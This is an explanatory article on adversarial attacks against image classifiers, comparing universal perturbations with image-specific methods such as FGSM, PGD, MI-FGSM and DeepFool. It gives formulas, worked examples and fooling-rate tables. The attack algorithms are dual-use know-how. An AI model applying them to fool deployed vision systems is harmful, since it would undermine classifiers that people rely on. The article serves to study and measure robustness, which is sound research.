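# How much weaker universal adversarial attacks are than image-specific attacks on image classifiers

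## Attacking one image and attacking every image at once

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". Small deliberate changes to the pixels can make it return the wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and on some datasets the changes were too small for a person to see. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and a procedure for finding one an attack.

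Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can also compute a single perturbation, add it to every picture, and change the network's answer on most of them. This shared perturbation is weaker than one made for a particular picture. How much weaker depends on the network, the pictures, the size of perturbation allowed and the image-specific attack used for comparison, since those attacks differ a good deal in strength.

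### What the classifier computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and each lies between 0 and 255. From this list the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A final operation, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where F(x)ᵢ is the probability of class i for picture x. The attacker therefore only has to make the probability of some wrong class slightly higher than that of the right one. This moves the picture across a decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible pictures where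 two classes tie for first place.

The label alone gives no hint about which way to push, because it stays the same until the moment it flips. Attackers therefore work with the loss, a single number for how badly the network is doing on a picture. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

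minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. At a probability of 90% the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ, lists for each pixel value how fast the loss would climb if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, produces the whole list in one backward pass. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the pictures alone. An attack, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain it to students, holds the weights fixed and optimises the picture.

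Computing that gradient requires the weights. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can still compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The attacks below are all white-box in their basic form.

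They are also all untargeted in that form, meaning any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label.

### How large a perturbation may be

Without a limit on size the problem is trivial. An attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half of its range can turn any picture a uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out. So every attack comes with a budget, usually written ε, and the budget only means something together with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation r:

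‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. For the perturbation (3, −4, 0), the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is 5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε, and changing fewer of them doesn't allow larger changes to the rest, whereas under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one value reduces how much the others can change.

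The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scales are easy to confuse. If all N pixel values change by exactly ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is ε√N, so an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on a picture with 150,528 values allows an ℓ2 norm of up to about 3,880. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their universal perturbations on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and, separately, an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. Each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average picture, but at this picture size the ℓ2 budget is only about half the largest ℓ2 norm that the ℓ∞ budget allows.

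Differences in pixel scale can also make budgets easy to misread. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and a budget of 8 then appears as 0.031. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perception, which would include both norms.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and it is one line:

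x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Each pixel value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Take a picture with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.3, −0.7, 0.1) and a limit of ε = 2. The signs are (+, −, +), so the changes are (+2, −2, +2). If the gradient stays constant over that distance, the loss rises by 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2, and no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit raises it more. The third pixel value moves as far as the second, although its slope is seven times smaller, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value.

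Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step instead follows the gradient itself: x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂. With the same Euclidean length as before, about 3.46, the changes are (+1.35, −3.16, +0.45) and the predicted rise is 2.66. Most of the change is now in the second pixel value, which moves further than the ℓ∞ budget allowed.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. A perturbation of size ε that matches the signs of the weights shifts the sum by εmn. The ℓ∞ budget does not grow with the number of pixels, but this shift does, so many tiny changes to a large image add up to a big one. Modern networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. FGSM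 relies on the assumption that a network is close enough to linear over a distance of ε.

Because logistic regression is a linear two-class model, FGSM gives the worst perturbation within the budget. FGSM raised such a model's error from 1.6% to 99% in telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of digit images. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, or about 64 on the 0–255 scale.

The perturbed image must still be a valid image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that implementations clip pixel values to the allowed range, so a value of 254 can increase by at most 1.

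For deep networks, the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the budget grows, so the direction FGSM picks is right only for a small distance. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of roughly 63–69% on FGSM images from ImageNet for ℓ∞ budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold larger budget changes the error by only about six points. Kurakin and colleagues found the same plateau on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network. Accuracy halved at the smallest budget, stayed at about that level until ε = 32, and fell further only when the noise was obscuring the picture.

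### Many small steps

The obvious fix is to take a small step, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, and other papers call it iterated FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and clipped after every step so that every value stayed within ε of the original. They ran 10 steps when ε was 8 and 20 steps when ε was 16.

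Mądry and colleagues recast it as projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard tool for optimisation under a constraint:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest picture within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value separately. For an ℓ2 budget, it shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

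A second step shows how repetition helps. With the same three pixel values, a budget of 2 and steps of α = 1.5, the first step gives (+1.5, −1.5, +1.5), starting from the unchanged picture to keep the arithmetic simple. The loss surface is curved, so the gradient at this new point is different, for example (0.2, −0.5, −0.05). The third slope has changed sign, so raising that pixel value further would now lower the loss. The second step adds (+1.5, −1.5, −1.5), for a total of (+3, −3, 0). The first two values are over budget, so the projection brings the total back to (+2, −2, 0). FGSM would have left the third value at +2, past the point where raising it stopped increasing the loss.

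The other addition is the random start. PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget around the original picture. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) treats this as the defining difference between PGD and iterated FGSM, but usage varies, and Mądry's own lecture notes describe PGD as starting from the original picture. Random starts are used because the loss surface has many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers the loss. An attack that always starts in the same place may always end at the same poor maximum. With random starts, the attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result.

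PGD's starting point had little effect on the loss it reached in experiments by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The maxima lay far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but had almost the same loss. The researchers conjecture from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. They concede that the experiments can't rule out a rare maximum with a much higher loss, and the conjecture rests on only two small datasets. It is still the best available reason for treating PGD as a stand-in for the strongest image-specific attack.

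In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran one-step FGSM and ten-step iterated FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that their networks had classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. To show how much the extra steps add, the figures below give the share of pictures that each network misclassified under each attack when the attacker had its weights.

| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
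|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

On Inception-ResNet v2, two image-specific attacks differ by 44 points on the same images with the same budget. The choice of image-specific attack can therefore shrink or widen the gap with a universal perturbation by that much.

### Steps with a memory

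Iterated attacks are less effective when the perturbation has to work on a network other than the one it was computed on. Dong and colleagues describe this in terms borrowed from training. FGSM "underfits" the network it attacks because its single straight step is too crude. Iterated FGSM "overfits" the network because it greedily follows the local slope into small pockets of high loss that a different network may not have in the same place.

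Their remedy is MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. It keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The sum starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep at each step. At μ = 0 the method is plain iterated FGSM, and at μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues settled on, all past gradients count equally. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts every gradient on the same scale. Otherwise a large gradient would dominate the sum, and Dong and colleagues had noticed that gradient sizes vary a lot from step to step. The step size is α = ε/T for T steps, so the perturbation can't exceed the ℓ∞ budget and needs no projection.

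With μ = 1, these formulas divide each of the two gradients from the PGD example by its ℓ1 norm and add the results. The first gradient, (0.3, −0.7, 0.1), has an ℓ1 norm of 1.1 and becomes (0.27, −0.64, 0.09). The second, (0.2, −0.5, −0.05), has an ℓ1 norm of 0.75 and becomes (0.27, −0.67, −0.07). Their sum is (0.54, −1.30, +0.02), with signs (+, −, +). PGD lowered the third pixel value at the second step because its slope had become slightly negative. With momentum, the value keeps rising because the earlier positive slope is slightly larger after normalization. If the slope stays negative, the sum will turn negative too, a step or so later.

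This steadiness helps attacks transfer to other networks, as intended. It adds almost nothing when the attacker has the target network's weights, because iterated FGSM already leaves hardly any room to improve. On the four networks in the table, MI-FGSM scored 100.0%, 99.9%, 99.5% and 98.5%, each within a tenth of a point of iterated FGSM.

### The shortest way across the boundary

FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. Another approach is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 for a chosen target label, using a slow general-purpose optimiser to find an approximate solution. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a much faster method with no target label. If the classifier were linear, its decision boundaries would be flat, and the smallest perturbation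 would move the picture straight to the nearest one. The distance to the boundary with class k would be the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between their gradients. DeepFool computes this distance for every other class, moves the picture to the closest boundary, recomputes the flat approximation there, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the picture past the boundary. The procedure is greedy and not guaranteed to find the true minimum, but the perturbations are still very small. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, their average ℓ2 norm was 0.19% of the picture's own norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. However, the FGSM figure uses a single ε for all pictures, chosen so that 90% are misclassified, while DeepFool fits the size to each picture.

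### One perturbation for all images

All four attacks take the picture as an input, and a universal perturbation does away with that. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it with two conditions. Let k(x) be the label the classifier gives to picture x, and let μ now stand for the distribution of natural pictures, the source from which new ones arrive (it has nothing to do with the decay factor in MI-FGSM). A vector v is a universal perturbation if

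‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here ξ is another symbol for the budget, p specifies the norm, and δ is the share of pictures on which the perturbation may fail, so a "universal" perturbation only has to work on most pictures. With p = ∞, ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, no pixel value moves by more than 10 and at least 80% of pictures change label. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* remarks that the perturbation should strictly be called "(δ, ξ)-universal", since the same v can meet the definition at one pair of values and fail at another.

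The second condition requires a changed label, which isn't quite the same as a wrong one, and the difference matters for measurement. The probability is also taken over all natural pictures, including those the attacker has never seen, so nobody can compute it directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, then counted changed labels on the 50,000 validation pictures, which they had not used to build it.

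In the three-pixel example, suppose the attacker uses v = (+2, −2, +2), the FGSM step for the first picture, on a second picture whose gradient is (−0.4, −0.2, 0.5). Adding v raises the second picture's loss by about −0.8 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6, whereas its own FGSM step, (−2, −2, +2), would have raised it by about 2.2. The shared perturbation is weaker because it moves the first pixel value in the wrong direction, which lowers the loss by about 0.8.

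The best possible image-specific attack is at least as strong as the best universal one with the same budget, because an image-specific attacker can always use the universal perturbation v. However, the attacks that people actually run are not the best possible. On Inception-ResNet v2, FGSM at a budget of 16 left almost 45% of the pictures correctly classified, while taking ten steps left 0.4%. A carefully optimised universal perturbation could therefore beat a single-step image-specific attack.

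An image-specific attacker must get the picture before the classifier does, compute at least one gradient for it on the target network or a substitute, and then replace the picture with the altered version. For a video feed, the attacker must repeat this for every frame. A universal attacker computes a single perturbation in advance, using the target network or a substitute and a sample of similar pictures. The attacker then only has to add that perturbation to each new picture, without knowing what the picture shows.

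## How a universal perturbation is computed

The definition of a universal perturbation v does not include a method for finding it. An attacker wants to maximise the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when v is added. Like a single label, this share gives no gradient to follow, so researchers optimise a different objective and then measure the fooling rate. The choice of objective greatly affects the result. On VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, fooling rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 10 rose from 78.3% in 2017 to more than 98% in 2022.

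### One image at a time: the 2017 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2017, assemble the shared perturbation out of image-specific ones. The attacker picks a set of sample images, a budget ξ and a target fooling rate 1 − δ, and starts from v = 0. Then:

1. Take the next image xᵢ and add the current v. If the network's label has already changed, skip this image.
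2. Otherwise run DeepFool, the attack that heads for the nearest decision boundary, starting from xᵢ + v. It returns an approximation to the smallest extra push that changes the label:

   Δvᵢ = argmin ‖r‖₂ such that k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ)

3. Add the push and project the total back into the budget: v ← P(v + Δvᵢ).
4. After the last image, add v to the whole sample and count the changed labels. Stop if their share has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

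The projection P is the same as in PGD. The push is always the shortest one in the ℓ2 norm, even when the budget is set in ℓ∞.

A toy case with two pixel values and two images shows how the procedure can fail. Suppose the boundaries are flat, image A changes label once 2v₁ + v₂ reaches 5, image B changes label once v₂ − v₁ reaches 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 2. Starting from zero, the shortest push that fools A is (+2, +1). The shortest push that then fools B is (−1, +1), which brings v to (1, 2). But this lowers 2v₁ + v₂ to 4, so A returns to its old label. On the second pass, the push for A is (+0.4, +0.2), and the projection trims the total from (1.4, 2.2) to (1.4, 2). This leaves 2v₁ + v₂ at 4.8, still too low to fool A. It also lowers v₂ − v₁ to 0.6, so B is no longer fooled, and the next push for B can't fully restore the difference because v₂ is already at its limit. From here on, v alternates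 between roughly (1.2, 2) and (1.4, 2) and fools neither image, although (1, 2) had fooled B.

Real images have many thousands of pixel values and real networks have curved boundaries, so the toy case only proves that this failure is possible. Still, no step of the algorithm compares how much a push helps on one image with how much it hurts on the others. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. The shortest push may also be the wrong one to add. According to Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Dai and Shu instead chose pushes that pointed roughly the same way as the previous one, and this raised the fooling rate by 9%.

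Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted a universal perturbation that was small enough and fooled enough images, not necessarily the best one. They note that shuffling the sample produces a different perturbation each time. Five perturbations for GoogLeNet, made from five shufflings, were nearly at right angles to each other, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Because the algorithm stops as soon as it reaches its target fooling rate, a reported rate may partly reflect the target.

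In their results, the VGG-16 perturbation fooled 78.5% of the images used to build it and 78.3% of the validation images, so it carried over to new images almost perfectly. But it missed more than a fifth of the images it was built on, and more sample images would not obviously have fixed that. Later results on the same network show that a better perturbation existed within the budget and the search had failed to find it.

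### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues dropped DeepFool and treated the problem as ordinary optimisation. With J as the loss and N sample images, they look for the v that solves

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

Computing the gradient over all N images at every step would be slow, so they use mini-batches, small groups of images drawn from the sample. In its PGD form, each step is

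v ← Π( v + α · sign( mean over the batch of ∇J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ) )

This update is the PGD step with the gradient averaged over a batch. The attacker also keeps a single perturbation v from one batch to the next, whereas ordinary PGD starts over for each image.

The two gradients from the earlier three-pixel example, (0.3, −0.7, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.2, 0.5), have a mean of (−0.05, −0.45, 0.3), so a full step at a budget of 2 is (−2, −2, +2). If the gradients stay constant, this step raises the first picture's loss by 1.0 and the second's by 2.2, an average of 1.6. The step made for the first picture alone raised them by 2.2 and 0.6, an average of 1.4. Averaging the gradients therefore reduces the first picture's increase by 1.2 but adds 1.6 to the second's.

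The update rule affects how much the perturbation lowers accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues compared four rules on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 42.6%, while PGD, Adam (an optimiser that adapts its step sizes) and ascent with momentum all reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Adam and PGD rescale the gradient, which makes them less sensitive to the choice of step size.

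### Why each image's loss needs a cap

The averaged objective is flawed because one image can supply nearly all of the average. This happens because cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90% on each of four images. If one perturbation lowers that probability to 10⁻¹³ on a single image and leaves the other three unchanged, the average cross-entropy loss is about 7.6. If another lowers it to 1% on all four, with some wrong class well ahead on each, the average loss is only 4.6. Gradient ascent on the average loss would therefore lead to the first perturbation, even though it fools the classifier on only one image instead of four.

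Shafahi and colleagues replace each image's loss with

min{ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), β }

With a cap of β = 9, the two averages become 2.3 and 4.6, which puts them in the right order. The cap also changes the gradient, because only images with a loss below β affect the next step. The 2017 algorithm similarly skipped images it had already fooled. With the cap, however, most images still contribute well after their labels have flipped, because a loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.01% for the correct class.

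In a test on Inception-V3, repeated with five random subsets of the training images, the attack was more effective with a cap of β = 9 than with no cap.

### How much the change of method gained

Shafahi and colleagues ran both methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet training images for ten passes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and measured accuracy on the validation images. Inception-V1's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 19.8% under the averaged-loss attack and to 40.7% under the 2017 algorithm. VGG-16's fell from 70.9% to 22.5% and 36.0%, respectively. They ran only the averaged-loss attack on two other networks, where accuracy fell from 76.8% to 16.4% for ResNet-152 and from 78% to 20.1% for Inception-V3.

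On Inception-V1, the 2017 algorithm left about twice as many images correctly classified. Slower progress may explain some of that difference, since the algorithm was limited to ten passes over 5,000 images and might have improved with more.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second comparison, this time with 10,000 training images, that includes the paper's own method, DM-UAP, described below. The figures are fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images at an ℓ∞ budget of 10, with each perturbation computed on the network it attacks.

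| Network | 2017 algorithm | Averaged loss | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84.28% | 96.30% | 97.19% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.01% | 86.09% | 93.28% |
| VGG-16 | 75.36% | 92.81% | 98.43% |
| VGG-19 | 74.77% | 92.90% | 97.81% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.36% | 90.33% | 92.90% |

Most of the improvement on every network comes from replacing DeepFool pushes with averaged gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 84.0% on ResNet-152 and 78.9% on GoogLeNet for the 2017 algorithm, both more than 20 points above the reruns in the first column. Different trained copies of the networks or different stopping settings could explain the gap, but either way, a comparison that relies on the 2017 algorithm depends a lot on who ran it.

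### Training a generator

Another approach is to train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe two examples from 2018, one of which is GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations). Its generator turns a random pattern into a perturbation, and a scaling step brings it within the budget. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to make the target network fail, while keeping the target's weights fixed. Another version of GAP produces a separate perturbation for each picture, which makes that version an image-specific attack.

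NAG (Network for Adversary Generation) trains a generator to produce many different universal perturbations. One part of the loss lowers the target classifier's confidence in the labels it originally predicted. Another part pushes apart the features that the classifier computes for different perturbations, so that the generator doesn't keep producing the same one.

On VGG-16, with the perturbation limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10, GAP fooled 83.7% of images. NAG fooled 77.57%, slightly fewer than the 2017 algorithm. On ResNet-152, NAG fooled 87.24%, compared with 84.0% for the 2017 algorithm. Zhang, Benz and colleagues consider the extra network that GAP and NAG use a drawback, because later methods got better results without one by updating the perturbation directly.

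### Attacking features and logits

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Several attacks are instead designed to disturb the numbers from which the network computes its probabilities.

An early version tries to change the output of a hidden layer as much as possible. For a small perturbation v, the change is roughly M·v, where M is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel value. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker looks for the v of a given size that makes ‖M·v‖ as large as possible, which is a generalised singular vector of M. A large change in a hidden layer doesn't necessarily move an image into another class, and the method fooled VGG-16 on only 52.0% of images.

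DF-UAP (2020) did much better, with 94.3% on VGG-16. Its inventors treated the perturbation as if it were a set of network weights and trained it with Adam and mini-batches, the standard tools for training a network. Cos-UAP (2021) kept that approach and compared the logits before and after the attack. It minimises their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂)

Here a is the vector of logits for the clean image, and b is the vector for the same image plus v. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker can compute it without correct labels. Its value always lies between −1 and 1, so no image can dominate the average and no cap is needed. Cos-UAP reached 97.4% on VGG-16.

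Papers that introduce a new loss often change the optimiser and settings too, so their reported results don't isolate the effect of the loss. Weng and colleagues therefore compared losses within the same training set-ups. The cosine loss gave the highest fooling rate overall for untargeted attacks.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, moved the same cosine loss back by one layer, to the features that enter the network's last linear layer. They reasoned from neural collapse, the observation that late in training the features of all images in a class shrink towards the class average. If the images of a class look nearly alike at that layer, a perturbation that works for one of them should work for the rest. The features also allow a wider choice of direction than the logits do. The perturbation starts at zero and is updated over ten passes through the images, in batches of 32. For each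 batch, they compute the average gradient of the cosine loss, take an Adam step, and clip every value of the perturbation to ±10.

FG-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 98.45% of images and ResNet-152 on 95.59%. Its lead over Cos-UAP on VGG-16 is only one percentage point, too small to show that neural collapse is the reason. The difference is clearer on vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another instead of sliding small filters across it. FG-UAP fooled one of these, DeiT-B, on 85.58% of images, compared with 69.25% for Cos-UAP.

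### Making the training images harder to fool

Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), left the search for v much as it was and changed the images. Before each update they run an image-specific attack in reverse. An ℓ2 version of MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, takes ten small steps that *lower* the loss, so that the network becomes more certain of the correct label. The universal perturbation then has to overcome this reinforced image x*:

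maximise over v: the average of [ min over x* near x of L(x* + v, y) ]

A perturbation that only just fools ordinary images will fail on the reinforced ones, so the search has to find something stronger.

Li and colleagues also lower the correct class's logit directly, because cross-entropy gradients can almost vanish depending on how confident the network is. They add a term that favors a v that produces similar logits on different images. The rate on VGG-16 was 97.51%. It fell to 94.49% when they replaced the reverse attack with random noise of the same size, so the direction of the reverse attack matters.

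DM-UAP, the 2025 method in the table above, extends the idea to the network. For each mini-batch, Zhang, Xu and colleagues first adjust a temporary copy of the network's weights in ten small steps to lower its loss on the clean images. They then reinforce the images against that adjusted copy, again in ten steps, before updating v. The permitted adjustments start small and grow over 20 passes, because training v against the largest adjustments from the start works poorly. The final v still targets the original network.

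### Doing without images

All of these attacks need sample pictures, but data-free attacks use only the network itself. The earliest, Fast Feature Fool (2017), looks for a perturbation that makes the activations in every layer as large as possible, on the theory that this will corrupt the features of any real picture. It fooled VGG-16 on 47.1% of images.

Later methods generated substitutes for the missing images. AAA (Ask, Acquire and Attack, 2018) first synthesises images that the network confidently assigns to each class, then trains a generator on them. It reached a fooling rate of 71.59%. A data-free version of the attack by Li and colleagues starts from plain grey images with a little noise and pushes each towards a random label. The resulting images look meaningless to a person, but the network responds to them as it would to real objects. This version raised the fooling rate to 94.50%.

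Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, took substitute images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a network may label a half-finished perturbation "safe" but label cropped parts of it "brain coral", "puck" or "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out random regions, enlarges them to full size and uses them as training images. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles these images and gives more weight to those that v has barely affected. PSP-UAP reached a fooling rate of 96.26% on VGG-16 without using any photographs.

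### Fooling rates from 2017 to 2026

The next table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images at an ℓ∞ budget of 10, where the attacker has the target network's weights. The figures for methods up to 2021 come from the survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, and the rest come from the papers that introduced the methods. Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced SGA, which combines gradients from many small batches into a steadier estimate. Lee and colleagues introduced TRM-UAP, another data-free attack on activations.

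| Method | Year | Real images used | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 2017 | yes | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| GAP | 2018 | yes | 83.7% | – |
| NAG | 2018 | yes | 77.57% | 87.24% |
| DF-UAP | 2020 | yes | 94.30% | 90.08% |
| Cos-UAP | 2021 | yes | 97.4% | 90.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 2022 | yes | 97.51% | 91.52% |
| FG-UAP | 2022 | yes | 98.45% | 95.59% |
| SGA | 2023 | yes | 97.83% | 92.86% |
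| DM-UAP | 2025 | yes | 98.43% | 92.90% |
| Fast Feature Fool | 2017 | no | 47.10% | – |
| AAA | 2018 | no | 71.59% | 60.72% |
| Li and colleagues | 2022 | no | 94.50% | 73.15% |
| TRM-UAP | 2023 | no | 94.30% | 67.46% |
| PSP-UAP | 2025 | no | 96.26% | 85.65% |

Differences of a point or two between papers mean little, because GD-UAP, a data-free method from 2018, scores 63.08% on VGG-16 in the survey and 90.01% in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. The broad pattern is much too large for such discrepancies to explain, at least on VGG-16, where five methods that use real images now exceed 97%.

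Attacks that use real images stopped improving on these two networks around 2022. DM-UAP doesn't beat FG-UAP on either network, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave FG-UAP out of their comparison. With little left to gain on VGG-16, recent work has aimed more at perturbations that transfer to other networks or that need few or no images. *LymphNode* (2026), a paper on controlling access to trained networks, still lists SGA and DM-UAP among the recent advances.

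*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and randomly alters the best of them, and repeats this for 64 generations. The attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. These results aren't comparable with those in the table because the method penalises the overall size of the perturbation instead of imposing an ℓ∞ limit of 10.

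### What this does to the measured gap

Any universal attack gives only a lower limit on what a single perturbation can achieve, so a weak one makes the gap between universal and image-specific attacks look larger than it is. If an image-specific attack fooled 99% of images on VGG-16 at a budget of 10, it would lead the 2017 algorithm by almost 21 points and FG-UAP by about half a point. Replacing the 2017 algorithm with FG-UAP narrows the gap by 20 points on VGG-16 and almost 12 on ResNet-152, whatever the image-specific attack's fooling rate. The gap in comparisons that use the 2017 algorithm, including many of the early ones, is therefore largely due to that algorithm's weakness.

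The best known universal attacks may still be weaker than the best possible ones. FG-UAP fails on about one image in seven on DeiT-B, and some of those failures may be unavoidable when every image shares one perturbation. But computing the loss on the features instead of the logits raised the success rate there by 16 points, so a better search might raise it further.

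## How the gap is measured

Researchers often score universal and image-specific attacks differently. Zhang, Benz and colleagues call the fooling rate the most widely adopted measure for universal attacks. Papers on image-specific attacks often report how many images the network still classifies correctly, or how many of its correct answers the attack makes wrong. The same two attacks can be 10 points apart on one measure and 25 points apart on another.

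### Three ways to count a success

Take N test images. Image xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ, the network labels it k(xᵢ), and the attacker adds a perturbation rᵢ. In a universal attack every rᵢ is the same v. Writing 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the measures are

fooling rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ k(xᵢ + rᵢ) ≠ k(xᵢ) ]

accuracy under attack = (1/N) Σ 1[ k(xᵢ + rᵢ) = yᵢ ]

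success rate = (1/M) Σ 1[ k(xᵢ) = yᵢ and k(xᵢ + rᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

where M is the number of images that the network labels correctly before the attack. The formulas for accuracy and success rate follow Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. A stronger attack has a higher fooling rate and success rate but leaves a lower accuracy.

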